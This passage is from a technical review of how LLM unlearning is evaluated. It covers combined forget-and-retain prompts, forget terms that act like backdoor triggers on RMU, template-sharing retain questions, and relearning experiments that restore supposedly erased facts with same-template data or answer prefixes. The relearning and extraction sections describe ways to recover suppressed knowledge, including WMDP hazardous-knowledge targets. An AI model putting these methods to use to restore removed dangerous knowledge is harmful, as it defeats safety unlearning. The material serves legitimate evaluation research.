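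To measure the effect, Thaker and colleagues asked retain questions alone and again beside a forget question, then scored only the part of the reply that answered the retain question. Scores fell sharply for the refusal-trained model and for ECO. ECO usually failed by treating the combined prompt as a forget question and suppressing both answers, which differs from its mistake in the example. Gradient ascent scored about the same in both conditions, but lower than the other two methods did on retain questions alone. It had run for only one pass over the forget corpus, so its stable score is weak evidence of what stronger unlearning would do.

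### Forget terms inside retain questions

The other repair keeps the retain question but adds a cue from the forget corpus. Thaker and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in WMDP's forget corpus. They first removed questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", for which the new option might have been correct. The right answer was still among the options, and a model that knew the answer had one fewer plausible distractor to reject.

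The original Zephyr-7B generally scored slightly higher on the altered questions. After RMU, the same change lowered the model's score by nearly 30 points on college biology and 28 points across MMLU, which left it close to chance. Another version of RMU adds latent adversarial training, which deliberately disturbs the model's activations during training so that forgotten knowledge is harder to recover. The model trained this way scored below chance in every subject tested. Since the alterations did not hurt the original model's performance, the drops came from unlearning rather than from the altered questions themselves.

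Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, compare unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which an attacker trains a model to misbehave whenever a trigger appears. The unlearning method RMU pushes activations on forget text in a random direction, so a term from that text can act as a trigger and make the model misbehave on a harmless question.

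They model the effect by writing the disturbed activation as z + ε, where z is the activation for the ordinary question and ε is small normal noise with variance η. To a first approximation, the change in the model's output is then also normal, with mean zero and covariance ηJᵀJ, where J measures how strongly the output responds to changes in the activation. The output is therefore less stable when a forget term displaces the activation further, or when the model's later layers respond more strongly to the displacement.

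Dang and colleagues argue that NPO and similar methods should share the weakness. If v is random noise with variance μ, and the model's error ℓ curves upward around the activation z, then on average:

ℓ(z + v) ≈ ℓ(z) + (μ/2) × Tr(H)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the error, and Tr(H), the sum of its diagonal entries, is positive. Adding noise to the activations on forget text therefore raises the error on that text. NPO also raises this error, but by a different method. Two methods that raise the same error can still fail differently on other questions, so the equation makes the shared weakness plausible but doesn't prove it. As a remedy, Dang and colleagues add small random noise to the activations on retain text during unlearning. They report more robust answers with little change in ordinary scores.

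An experiment by Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, supports the idea that the direction of the displacement matters. Their method, also called RA², pulls activations on forget text toward nearby activations from retain text. With this pull, Zephyr-7B scored 29.3% on WMDP biology, 56.6% on MMLU and 43.0% on MMLU questions that followed a WMDP question. When they reversed the direction to push activations away, the first two scores barely changed, at 29.5% and 57.1%, so separate forget and retain tests would not have distinguished the two versions. The third score, however, fell to 24.0%.

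### BLUR: overlap added to four benchmarks

Some questions belong to neither group. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) give the example of a patient asking whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraines. This is an ordinary medical question, but botulinum toxin is also a possible bioweapon. Their benchmark, BLUR, does not specify how a model should answer such questions. It applies both repairs described above to TOFU, Who's Harry Potter, WMDP and RWKU, and adds texts for further training.

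To make combined questions, Hu and colleagues put a retain question after each forget question:

- For TOFU, they joined 400 questions about forgotten authors to questions about remembered ones.
- For Who's Harry Potter, they had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 200 questions about the novels and joined them to questions drawn from 1,000 about ten other fiction series.
- For WMDP, they turned biology and chemistry items into open questions, dropped those that made no sense without their options, and drew retain questions from 713 on seven college subjects.
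- For RWKU, they removed duplicates, kept at most ten questions per person, and paired the remaining 1,702 with questions on subjects such as films and car brands.

RWKU's neighbour questions were not used because effective unlearning might change the model's answers to them, but leaving them out also makes the two halves of each prompt easier to tell apart.

Hu and colleagues tested gradient ascent and NPO, each with and without the KL term, and SCRUB, which trains a model to match the original model's predictions on retain text and diverge from them on forget text. They used ROUGE-L recall to compare each answer with the original model's answer to the retain question alone. Each cell below gives the score for the retain question alone, followed by the score for the combined prompt.

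| Method | Who's Harry Potter | WMDP | RWKU | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.31 → 0.14 | 0.23 → 0.06 | 0.25 → 0.09 | 0.32 → 0.31 |
| Gradient ascent + KL term | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0.29 → 0.08 | 0.26 → 0.09 | 0.59 → 0.38 |
| NPO | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0.19 → 0.06 | 0.19 → 0.05 | 0.52 → 0.30 |
| NPO + KL term | 0.30 → 0.14 | 0.20 → 0.03 | 0.21 → 0.06 | 0.57 → 0.36 |
| SCRUB | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.33 → 0.10 | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.48 → 0.28 |

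Hu and colleagues conclude that simple methods do better on average than more recent ones. On combined prompts, gradient ascent roughly matches NPO on Who's Harry Potter, WMDP and TOFU, and beats it on RWKU. But gradient ascent also forgot less on RWKU, where its answers to forget questions had an overlap of 0.18 with the original model's, compared with 0.11 for NPO. On RWKU, the ranking of all five methods by retained knowledge in combined prompts is the exact reverse of their ranking by forgetting, and on WMDP it is nearly the reverse. Much of gradient ascent's advantage over NPO on RWKU may therefore come from weaker unlearning.

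TOFU is the exception, because gradient ascent forgot the most there and still lost almost no performance when the questions were combined, much as in Thaker and colleagues' test. However, its answers to retain questions asked alone were close to nonsense. Their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the original model, was 163, compared with 3.7 for the combined prompts. The small difference in the table therefore partly reflects the model's poor performance on those questions before they were combined.

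Hu and colleagues made the altered multiple-choice questions by replacing one wrong MMLU option with a random term from a list of those frequent in the forget corpus. On the WMDP version, RMU's score fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. Gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB stayed within two points of their scores on the unaltered questions, and some improved. This counts against Dang and colleagues' prediction that methods like NPO share RMU's weakness, at least when only one such term appears among the options. NPO still did badly on combined questions, so one repair is not enough.

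BLUR's third component tests relearning, which can occur because unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it from the weights. Hu and colleagues wrote texts related to the target to three different degrees, none of which contains the answers to the forget questions. For WMDP, these were related biology, general college biology and Lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler text. After gradient ascent, the model's answers to WMDP forget questions had an overlap of 0.12 with the original model's. Training on related biology raised this to 0.31, general biology to 0.17 and Lorem ipsum to 0.15. They left out TOFU because the authors in it are invented, which makes it hard to grade how closely other text relates to them.

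They report that all the texts brought some knowledge back, but on RWKU the filler text lowered the score for all three methods they tested. For NPO on RWKU, a text about car brands restored slightly more overlap (0.26) than one about films and celebrities (0.25). Since car brands have little to do with a celebrity's life, some of the increase probably comes from the damaged model learning to write normal sentences again, which raises its overlap with the original's wording whether or not the facts are right.

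A filter could still satisfy BLUR's combined prompts with no change to the model by separating the two questions, searching each for a forbidden name or subject, and passing on only the permitted one. Hu and colleagues recognise that their prompts are simple concatenations, and they wrote 50 questions that are harder to split. One, about how the One Ring and the Elder Wand show the corrupting influence of power, requires knowledge of both *The Lord of the Rings* and Harry Potter.

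Hu and colleagues had another model, o3-mini, give each answer two scores from 1 to 5, one for saying nothing informative about Harry Potter and one for being right about *The Lord of the Rings*. Most answers scored 5 for forgetting, but more than 80% scored below 3 for retained knowledge. After gradient ascent, for example, one model just repeated the question, which scored 5 for forgetting and 1 for retained knowledge. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, it is unclear what a good answer would look like, since a model with no knowledge of the Elder Wand cannot make the comparison.

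### The original model as a control

Combined prompts are harder even without unlearning, because a model may answer only one question, mix the two up or word its second answer differently. Measuring the effect of unlearning therefore requires testing the original model on the same prompts. Hu and colleagues do not report the original model's ROUGE score on combined questions, but their example suggests that it would be well below 1. When asked only about Euler's theorem, the original Zephyr-7B gave a statement about powers of a number and a prime, but in the combined prompt it began with a number's distinct prime factors. The drop in the table above includes this kind of variation, so it overstates the effect of unlearning by an unknown amount.

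Three of the researchers behind DUSK, Jeung, Yoon and No (2025), in *SEPS*, used a different control. They gave TOFU models prompts with two retain questions and prompts with two forget questions, as well as mixed prompts in both orders. Their separability score is:

separability = max(retain score − forget score, 0)

Each term averages the scores from the two orders of the mixed prompt. A model scores about zero if it answers both questions or neither.

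Ten existing methods scored poorly on separability. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, a method that trains the model toward uniform predictions on forget text scored 0.72 for retained knowledge and 0.97 for forgetting on separate questions, but only 0.04 for separability. The best of the ten reached 0.28. Models generally answered a retain question worse when it appeared beside a forget question than beside another retain question, so the forget content caused at least part of the loss. In models trained without a set refusal, the retain score in mixed prompts fell to about the score for a forget question asked alone.

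Models trained to say "I don't know" also had trouble with the two-question format itself. They did worse on the second of two retain questions than on a single forget question. With two forget questions, they revealed more of the first answer than when that question came alone. BLUR always puts the retain question second, and the refusing model in Thaker and colleagues' example also got the forget question first. If a refusal-trained model fails a retain question in second place, that is therefore weak evidence that it confuses forget and retain knowledge.

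Jeung and colleagues repaired much of the failure by including mixed prompts in the unlearning data. This raised separability to 0.55 for refusals but slightly lowered some ordinary scores. The improvement extended to prompts with up to eight questions. But the model could still use the author names to decide which questions to refuse. Better separability shows that it can apply its rule to each question separately, which is useful to users, but does not show whether the facts it was meant to forget are still in the weights.

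The early demonstrations mainly used Llama-2-7B and Zephyr-7B, which are now old. Ling and colleagues ran similar tests on Zephyr-7B and the newer Qwen3-8B, this time including the original models. In one test, they inserted forget-related content into MMLU questions. In another, they placed a WMDP question before each MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary MMLU | Forget content inserted | After a WMDP question |
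|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, RA² | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 72.9 | 71.9 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 57.3 | 54.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, RA² | 66.6 | 66.0 | 50.6 |

A preceding WMDP question lowered the original Zephyr-7B's score by about 2 points and the RMU version's by 27, so the format explains little of the loss. Such a question did not lower the original Qwen3-8B's score but lowered the RMU version's by about 13 points, so the weakness is not confined to older models. RA², a method designed to prevent this weakness, reduced the loss on Zephyr-7B but not on Qwen3-8B.

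Inserted content is a less reliable test. It lowered RMU's score by about 4 points on Zephyr-7B here, compared with 11 in BLUR and 28 when Thaker and colleagues used "SARS-CoV-2". The choice of term probably explains some of the difference, and RMU's settings may too. A single result from such a test reflects the particular trigger more than the method in general. All of these experiments with combined or altered questions used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in much larger models is unknown.

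### When a filter is good enough

A filter can be a reasonable way to stop a model from giving an answer. Liu and colleagues assume that users can reach the model only through a chat window or an API, so only its outputs matter to them. A provider can install a filter soon after someone reports a problem, and the resources needed to build it do not grow with the size of the model. Thaker and colleagues agree that filters can work very well, possibly better than methods that change the weights, and do not want benchmarks to exclude them.

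They want researchers to state the conditions under which a method should hold, including what users may ask, whether they can download the weights, how much the interface reveals about the model's probabilities, and whether an earlier version remains available. In their own tests, they use about the mildest conditions possible, with ordinary English questions on the benchmark's subject and no deliberate attack. They also suggest reserving "unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training data, and calling the suppression of a topic "censorship" or "alignment".

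The company that trained on Edda Marlow's profile could reasonably use a filter to keep its chatbot from revealing her birthplace. It would need to know how often the filter misses questions that describe her without naming her, and how often it blocks harmless questions that mention her. TOFU's separate question sets don't measure either rate. If the company later published the model's weights, anyone could run the model without the filter and ask where she was born.

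## Questions that share a template

A question template is the wording of a question with its entities taken out, such as "When was X born?". If a method uses many questions of this form to train a model not to answer, the model may stop answering such questions about anyone, while the birth dates stay in its weights.

Most unlearning methods work on whole answers. Gradient ascent, for example, raises the average prediction error over all the tokens of an answer. In "Edda Marlow was born in 1961", only the year needs to be forgotten, but raising the error on "was born in" increases the average just as much. If the forget corpus contains forty such answers about forty people, each year appears in one or two of them, while "was born in" appears in all forty. Updates against the shared words therefore reinforce each other more than updates against the years do, and the easiest way to raise the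 average error is to make the model bad at producing sentences of this form.

If unlearning leaves a model unable to phrase the answer to "When was Edda Marlow born?", the forget score overstates how well the model has forgotten the year. The model also fails the same question about people it was not supposed to forget, but retain questions about chemistry will not detect this over-forgetting.

### A similarity score for questions

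Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, measured the damage to retained knowledge. To find questions with the same template, they had GPT-4o replace names, dates, organisations, titles and awards with a placeholder. They then calculated the Levenshtein distance between the masked questions, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other:

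similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer string

Chang and Lee call two questions syntactically similar if they score at least 0.75 and syntactically different if they score 0.4 or less.

For example, "When was Edda Marlow born?" becomes "When was {X} born?", which has 18 characters including spaces and braces. "Where was Jonas Marlow born?" becomes "Where was {X} born?", which has 19. Turning "When" into "Where" takes two edits, replacing "n" with "r" and adding "e", so the similarity is 1 − 2/19, or 0.89, even though one question asks for a date and the other for a place.

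Word order can have the opposite effect. "When was {X} born?" and "{X} was born when?" ask for the same fact in the same words, but turning one into the other takes 11 edits. Their similarity is 1 − 11/18, or 0.39, so the pair counts as syntactically different.

### How much template-sharing questions lose

In their main experiment, Chang and Lee made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 150 question-answer pairs about ten famous people. They compared three sets of neighbour questions:

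- Domain neighbours are 150 questions about other people in the same professions.
- Entity neighbours are 182 questions about people closely associated with the targets. Each person's Wikipedia page and the target's page must link to each other.
- Template-sharing neighbours are 212 questions about unrelated entities, made by filling templates from the forget questions with new names.

The researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly before unlearning. The domain and entity questions all had to differ in syntax from the forget questions, so any extra loss on the third set would suggest that the shared template was the cause.

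The paper's score combines word overlap, the probability of the correct answer, closeness in meaning and entailment. Before unlearning, the score was 0.712 for entity neighbours, 0.727 for domain neighbours and 0.770 for template-sharing questions. Each method was adjusted until it had forgotten the targets to a similar degree. The table gives the share of its original score that each set lost, calculated from the paper's results. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains the model to prefer a refusal to the original answer, while refusal training teaches it to say "I don't know".

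| Method | Entity neighbours | Domain neighbours | Template-sharing questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| Refusal training | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| DPO | 76% | 70% | 82% |

Questions that shared the forget template lost the most under every method. This held when Chang and Lee tried one other setting for gradient ascent and two for each of the other methods. The difference was moderate, though, because neighbours that did not share the template also lost between two-fifths and three-quarters of their score.

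The evidence from TOFU is less clear. Chang and Lee report that template-sharing questions lost more than domain neighbours there too, but their detailed scores show the opposite. With gradient ascent, the domain neighbours lost 42% and the template-sharing questions 35%. With DPO, the losses were 55% and 42%, and with NPO they were about equal. Swapping the two column headings would make the scores agree with the text, so this may be a labelling error. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the finding depends on the experiment with famous people.

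### Template-sharing questions as retain data

Chang and Lee also tested which neighbours make the best retain data by running each of the four methods with each neighbour set as the retain data. With ordinary training on the retain data, scores on template-sharing questions fell by 47% on average when the retain data shared their template, and by about 61% when it consisted of domain or entity neighbours. With the KL term, they fell by 58% and about 66%, respectively.

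Individual results vary around the average. For NPO with ordinary retain training, template-sharing retain data gave a score of 0.374 on template-sharing questions, while retain data from domain neighbours gave 0.409. Chang and Lee describe using the same three sets for training and testing. Unless they divided each set, some of the gain comes from testing the model on its own retain data.

The results for gradient ascent show how much the choice of retain data can matter. All the scores below except those in the first two rows come from runs with ordinary training on the retain data.

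| Retain data | Entity neighbours | Domain neighbours | Template-sharing questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.712 | 0.727 | 0.770 |
| None | 0.411 | 0.415 | 0.375 |
| Domain neighbours | 0.317 | 0.356 | 0.239 |
| Entity neighbours | 0.432 | 0.459 | 0.287 |
| Template-sharing questions | 0.362 | 0.395 | 0.535 |

The model scored lower on template-sharing questions when the retain data covered related people than when there was no retain data. Some of this difference may come from the settings, which Chang and Lee retuned for each run to reach a similar level of forgetting. The run with template-sharing retain data also forgot slightly less than the others, which would have helped its scores.

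### Relearning from the same wording

The evidence so far concerns knowledge the model should keep. Researchers can use relearning to examine knowledge it should have lost. Relearning is the return of supposedly removed knowledge after further training on data that does not contain it. A model retrained without the forget data has nothing to recover, so if an unlearned model recovers a fact and the retrained one doesn't, the unlearned model must still have held some trace of it.

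In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) cite a finding by Deeb and Roger that training on seemingly unrelated subjects such as chemistry could undo the unlearning of business questions from MMLU. Others had explained relearning mainly by topic. Hu and colleagues, for example, ranked BLUR's relearning texts by relevance. Yoon and colleagues tested whether wording explains relearning better than topic does.

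In one experiment, researchers took a Llama-2-7B model trained on TOFU and made it forget ten of the dataset's 200 authors. The target questions gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. For example, one described an author born in Kuwait City in 1956, and the answer was Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The researchers then trained the model further on one of two sets. The same-topic set contained the other questions about the ten forgotten authors, and the same-template set contained full-name questions about authors the model was supposed to remember. Average similarity to the target questions was 0.23 for the same-topic set and 0.45 for the same-template set.

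After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the same-topic set restored no names, while training on the same-template set restored some within a few updates. In one comparison by Yoon and colleagues, the model produced 20% of the forgotten names after 11 steps on the same-template set and 80% after 23, but none after 47 steps on the same-topic set. SCRUB suppressed the names earlier than gradient ascent or NPO, but training on the same-template set restored them completely. Models trained only to refuse also recovered nearly everything within a few steps.

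The same-topic result is surprising because that set contains the missing names. One of its answers, "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, Kuwait", is almost the target fact in reverse, but it did not help the model get from the birthplace to the name. A retrained model produced none of the names after training on either set, so the same-template data cannot have supplied the answers. The success rates move in steps of a tenth, which suggests about ten target questions, so the exact percentages mean little. But the contrast between the two sets appeared with all three methods, whether unlearning changed all the model's weights or only a small set of added weights.

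The result means that a failed attempt at relearning is weak evidence of removal. An evaluator who had fine-tuned the model only on text about the forgotten authors would have concluded that the names were gone. Similarly, a company that lets customers fine-tune its model could reject training data that mentions the forgotten authors and still accept questions about other authors that bring the names back.

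### Similarity to the forget corpus or to the test

TOFU's forget corpus has the same wording as its forget questions, so training on similar questions might only teach the model how to answer the test. A Harry Potter experiment by Yoon and colleagues has the same weakness. They made Llama-2-7B forget fan discussions and trivia, then tested it on ten trivia questions such as "What is Harry Potter's birthday?" Training the model afterwards on passages about Harry Potter restored little, even though the passages contained full or partial answers to five of the ten questions. It recovered a great deal when trained on questions and answers about other fictional worlds, such as "What is Frodo Baggins's birthday?"

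GPT-4o graded the answers, and some scores rose above those of the original model. Recovered knowledge alone would not normally have that effect, so the new training probably also improved how the model answered short questions. No retrained model was available for measuring the size of that improvement.

WMDP allows a better test, since its forget corpus looks nothing like its questions. Yoon and colleagues took a few paragraphs from an article on ACE, an enzyme that helps regulate blood pressure, and wrote five questions about them. After gradient ascent on WMDP's forget corpus, Zephyr-7B did badly on the questions. They then tried two kinds of nonsense as relearning data:

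- Text resembling the forget corpus kept the article's sentences but replaced the words that answered the questions. One sentence read "Both caravans contain a characteristic basilican motif".
- Text resembling the test kept the form of the five questions but changed their subject, as in "Where is celestial silica visible?"

Training on the altered article restored much more of the model's score than training on the altered questions did. After about 24 steps, the score was nearly back to its original level. This is evidence against the idea that relearning only teaches the format of the test. Recovery seems to depend on similarity to the text used for unlearning.

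The experiment does not rule out topic as an explanation, because the altered article still names ACE and describes where in the body it is "widely expressed". The altered article also keeps long stretches of the original wording, so it matches the original much more closely than text that shares only a sentence structure. The experiment used only five questions about one passage, so it is a useful check on the TOFU result but not a general measurement.

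### Template tokens and keyword tokens

To find out what unlearning had suppressed, Yoon and colleagues divided each answer into template tokens and keyword tokens. One answer begins "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City", goes on to the date of birth and ends with "is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". The keyword tokens are the name, and the template tokens are everything before it. They then calculated:

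loss ratio = average loss on template tokens / average loss on keyword tokens

The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to it. A ratio above 1 means that the model assigns a lower probability per token to the standard phrasing than to the name it was supposed to forget. During ordinary unlearning on TOFU, the ratio rose steadily, so the method was increasingly suppressing the phrasing.

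Yoon and colleagues treat a ratio near 1 as balanced suppression, but the retrained model's ratio should be well below 1, which suggests a lower target. That model was trained on the same phrasing in answers about the other 190 authors, so it should predict the template tokens well and the missing name poorly. A method that reaches 1 has improved on ordinary unlearning but probably still damages the phrasing more than it should.

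The ratio describes probabilities, so Yoon and colleagues also tested the text the model generated. They gave it the target question and the start of the answer, up to the word "is", and let it continue. It produced the forgotten name about 90% of the time, even after enough unlearning to suppress most answers to the question alone, so the ordinary forget score had failed to detect names that the model still held.

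### Varying the syntax of the forget data

If repeated wording gives unlearning an easy target, varying the wording should direct it at the facts instead. Yoon and colleagues call this syntactic diversification. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each target question in a different form and left the answers unchanged. One version starts with a statement about a future author born in Kuwait City and ends with "do you know who it was?" They removed versions that changed the meaning or were too similar to one another. Average similarity between the forget questions and the same-template relearning questions fell from 0.45 to 0.22.

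With gradient ascent on the varied questions, the loss ratio settled near 1, and the model needed fewer steps to forget. After 50 steps of unlearning, training on the same-template set no longer restored any names. Supplying the beginning of the answer still extracted 30% of the names after 25 steps, but none at later checkpoints. Variations written by Llama-3-8B worked almost as well as those written by GPT-4o.

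However, the relearning test may favour the new method, because it used questions in the original template, which no longer matched the varied forget questions. The WMDP experiment suggests that relearning data is most effective when it resembles the text used for unlearning. A harder test would therefore use questions about other authors in the same varied wordings. Supplying the start of the answer also failed to extract names, which is stronger evidence for the method because that test does not depend on the wording of relearning data.

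Diversification also reduced the damage to retained knowledge. The table compares ROUGE scores after unlearning with the original and varied questions.

| Retain questions | Original forget questions | Varied forget questions |
|---|---|---|
| Other TOFU authors | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Real authors | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| World facts | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Yoon and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the smaller number of steps. Models trained on the full TOFU dataset normally score close to 1 on the other authors, so even with varied questions, the model lost much of what it knew about them.

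### Two ways to miss the damage

These scores show that retain questions worded unlike the forget questions can miss damage. An evaluator who asked only about world facts would have found little harm from either version of unlearning and almost no difference between them. Questions about the other TOFU authors, which share a format and many templates with the forget questions, show the largest loss: the original version destroyed nearly all of the model's knowledge of those authors. The two groups of questions differ in more than wording, however. The model had learned the TOFU authors through recent fine-tuning and most world facts in pretraining, which may have made the world facts harder to erase.

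Adding template-sharing questions to a test is not enough if the retain data already uses that template. In Chang and Lee's experiment with gradient ascent and template-sharing retain data, template-sharing questions lost 31% of their original score. Entity neighbours lost 49% and domain neighbours 46%, slightly more than they had lost with no retain data. An evaluator who tested only template-sharing questions would have reported a large improvement and missed that the retain data did not protect other knowledge.

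This doesn't always happen. When Chang and Lee used the KL term with the same method and retain data, scores on all three sets rose to between 0.46 and 0.49. An evaluator can't tell which outcome has occurred from the score on the protected template alone. For Marlow's profile, an evaluator could put "When was X born?" in the retain loss, then test other people's birth dates with both that wording and new wording. The evaluator could also test a different template that appears in the forget questions but not in the retain loss.

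### What the similarity scores measure

Edit distance compares characters in order, so it measures syntax only indirectly. In the worked examples, two questions about different facts scored 0.89, while two versions of the same question scored 0.39. Scores also depend on whether names are masked. Yoon and colleagues describe a score with no masking, which probably helps explain why questions with almost identical form averaged only 0.45.

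In *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2025) asked a language model to write retain questions with the same kind of interrogative structure as their forget questions. They measured similarity with edit distance and report a mean of 40%. Chang and Lee would classify a pair with that score as syntactically different, so "syntactic similarity" has different meanings in the two studies.

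Yoon and colleagues addressed the problem with two further measures, one based on the sequence of parts of speech and the other on shared pieces of parse trees, which represent grammatical structure. By both measures, the same-template set was closer to the target questions, at 0.64 against 0.34 for parts of speech and 0.50 against 0.15 for parse trees. They then used each of the three measures to choose the 190 most similar questions as relearning data, and recovery was almost identical, between 60% and 80%. But TOFU has 190 retained authors, and if each has about one full-name question, the three sets of relearning data may have been nearly the same. The similar recovery is therefore weak evidence about which measure would work best on more varied text.

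None of these measures separates a question's wording from the kind of fact it asks for. "When was X born?" always asks for a birth date, so a model that has become worse at birth dates in general would look the same as one that reacts to the template. Chang and Lee came closest to separating the two by rewording their retain questions after unlearning. The questions that had originally shared a template still lost more, by 2 to 9 percentage points, which suggests that the effect goes beyond exact wording and may come from the kind of fact. However, those questions also started from a higher score, 0.702 against 0.617, and after unlearning both groups had nearly the same score. Much of the difference in relative loss comes from the higher starting score.

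Topic appears to matter less than earlier researchers assumed, but the experiments do not rule out its influence. When Yoon and colleagues repeated BLUR's relearning tests with the same number of training steps for each text, relevant texts lost most of their advantage. They attribute the remaining advantage to syntactic similarity, though the texts' similarity scores differed by at most 0.05. On WMDP and RWKU, the most relevant text was also the most similar in form, so either property could explain its effect.

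Chang and Lee offer another argument against topic as the cause of the losses. Among template-sharing questions, scores fell more for those about companies, products and fictional works than for those about people, although all the targets were people. But the scores they list for gradient ascent and NPO are identical in all four non-human categories, which suggests a copying error. Elsewhere they found the greatest losses among template-sharing questions that also shared a profession or a close association with a target. Their entity neighbours may also understate the effect of association because, as Bushipaka and colleagues point out, a rule that requires Wikipedia pages to link to each other leaves out a birthplace whose page never mentions the person born there.

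## Questions that share an entity

Forget and retain questions can ask about different facts but involve the same person, place or work. For example, if a model has to forget the cellist Edda Marlow, it may be unclear whether it should still answer questions about her twin brother, her teacher or the festival where she made her debut. An evaluator may have to decide the right answers to such questions before judging the model, whereas the right answer is clear when a retain question shares only a template with the target.

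### Forgetting a person and forgetting a fact

Most facts about a person are also facts about someone or something else. The triple (Edda Marlow, teacher, Tomas Reyl) belongs to Reyl's biography as much as to Marlow's. An entity-level target consists of every fact that involves the entity, on either side of the relation. A fact-level target consists only of listed facts, and the model should keep everything else about the entity. The two targets call for different answers to some of the same questions:

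| Question | Target: everything about Marlow | Target: only her birthplace |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Edda Marlow born? | Forget | Forget |
| Who taught Edda Marlow? | Forget | Retain |
| Which cellist did Tomas Reyl teach? | Forget | Retain |
| Who is Jonas Marlow's twin sister? | Forget | Retain |
| What does Jonas Marlow paint? | Retain | Retain |
| In which country is Bergen? | Retain | Retain |

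The questions about Reyl's pupil and Jonas's sister cause the most trouble. They look like questions about other people, so someone writing neighbour questions could easily include them. But a model that has forgotten Marlow entirely must fail them.

*OPT-OUT* (Choi, Rim and colleagues, 2024) argues that real requests are often entity-level, because people who use their right to erasure want all their data removed. A request to remove one document, such as the magazine profile, covers whatever facts the model could have learned only from that document. These may include facts about other people, so the request fits neither description exactly.

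### Direct and indirect neighbours

Bushipaka and colleagues distinguish direct neighbours, which are linked to the target, from indirect neighbours, which are of the same kind but not linked to it. Bergen, Jonas and Reyl are direct neighbours of Marlow, and a Norwegian cellist who never met her is an indirect one. TOFU has only indirect neighbours, since its retained authors share a profession with the forgotten ones, while RWKU has only direct neighbours. Neither benchmark can therefore show whether a method harms one group more than the other.

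Jin and colleagues filtered the people and things linked from a target's Wikipedia page by popularity and by GPT-4's judgement of how they related to the target. In their example, a model that has to forget Stephen King should no longer be able to identify who wrote *The Shining*, but should still be able to identify who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

The table shows some of their results for LLaMA3-8B, averaged over 100 people whom the model had to forget one at a time. All scores except MMLU measure word overlap with the correct answer. The neighbour questions are either fill-in-the-blank sentences or ordinary questions.

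| Method | Forget questions | Neighbours, fill in the blank | Neighbours, ordinary questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6 | 95.6 | 85.3 | 65.7 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 12.8 | 65.0 | 46.5 | 63.6 |
| Refusal training | 33.1 | 86.9 | 45.6 | 65.4 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 76.0 | 69.9 | 64.8 |
| Gradient ascent, model's own text | 41.9 | 84.6 | 73.6 | 64.9 |
| Gradient ascent, Wikipedia text | 41.4 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 65.5 |

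MMLU scores hardly changed, so the neighbour questions revealed side effects that a general exam did not. Not all of these side effects are lost knowledge. Prompting the model to behave as if it had forgotten the target lowered its score on ordinary neighbour questions by almost 39 points, even though its weights were unchanged. After refusal training, the score fell by 40 points on ordinary questions but only 9 on fill-in-the-blank sentences, so the model still contained much of the knowledge it refused to give.

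The two versions of gradient ascent differ only in the forget corpus, which was either text the model had written about the target or the target's Wikipedia page. Both removed about the same amount of knowledge about the target, but the Wikipedia version did more harm to neighbours. Jin and colleagues suggest this is because the page contains a lot of irrelevant information. A page about King presumably names films and actors, so the training probably worked directly against facts that the neighbour questions test. Some of the harm was more general, though, since the model's prediction error on unrelated passages also more than tripled.

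### Neighbours that are all people

Choi and colleagues chose neighbours more narrowly for their dataset, ELUDe, which has 20 famous targets with ten neighbours each. A neighbour's Wikipedia page and the target's must link to each other, and the neighbour must rank in the top ten by page views over three years. Neighbours must also be people, so Stephen King's cannot include the film of *The Shining*, his publisher or his home town.

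Restricting neighbours to people makes it harder to identify why scores drop. Neighbours who are people invite the same kinds of question as the target, about birth dates, careers and families, so they resemble indirect neighbours as well as direct ones. When Chang and Lee compared mutually linked people with others in the same profession, scores fell by about the same proportion in both groups, which is little evidence that the link itself mattered. The page-view filter also limits the test to neighbours the model probably knows well. The test therefore provides little evidence about obscure relatives or colleagues, who may be the ones a private person's request affects.

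Choi and colleagues use 80% of the retain questions in ELUDe for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. If they split the questions by question and not by person, every neighbour in the test also appeared in the training data. A good score would then show that a method can preserve knowledge about neighbours it was trained on, but not whether it can do so for other neighbours.

In their results for Phi-3.5, a small model from Microsoft, retain quality rose from 34.9 before unlearning to between 47.3 and 49.4 after unlearning with retain data, for all five methods. Retain quality combines several scores on neighbour questions and general instructions. Unlearning a person should not improve a model's knowledge of that person's associates, so the retain data must have taught it facts or a style of answering. That gain hides any damage from unlearning. On Llama-3.1-8B, retain quality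 fell from 51.2 to about 46, so retain data does not always hide the damage.

Choi and colleagues also tried using only general instructions as retain data, with no neighbours. Averaged over five methods, the model forgot about as much and did about as well on general benchmarks, but retain quality was much worse. An evaluation without neighbour questions would have shown almost no difference between the two versions.

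### Which neighbours to train on

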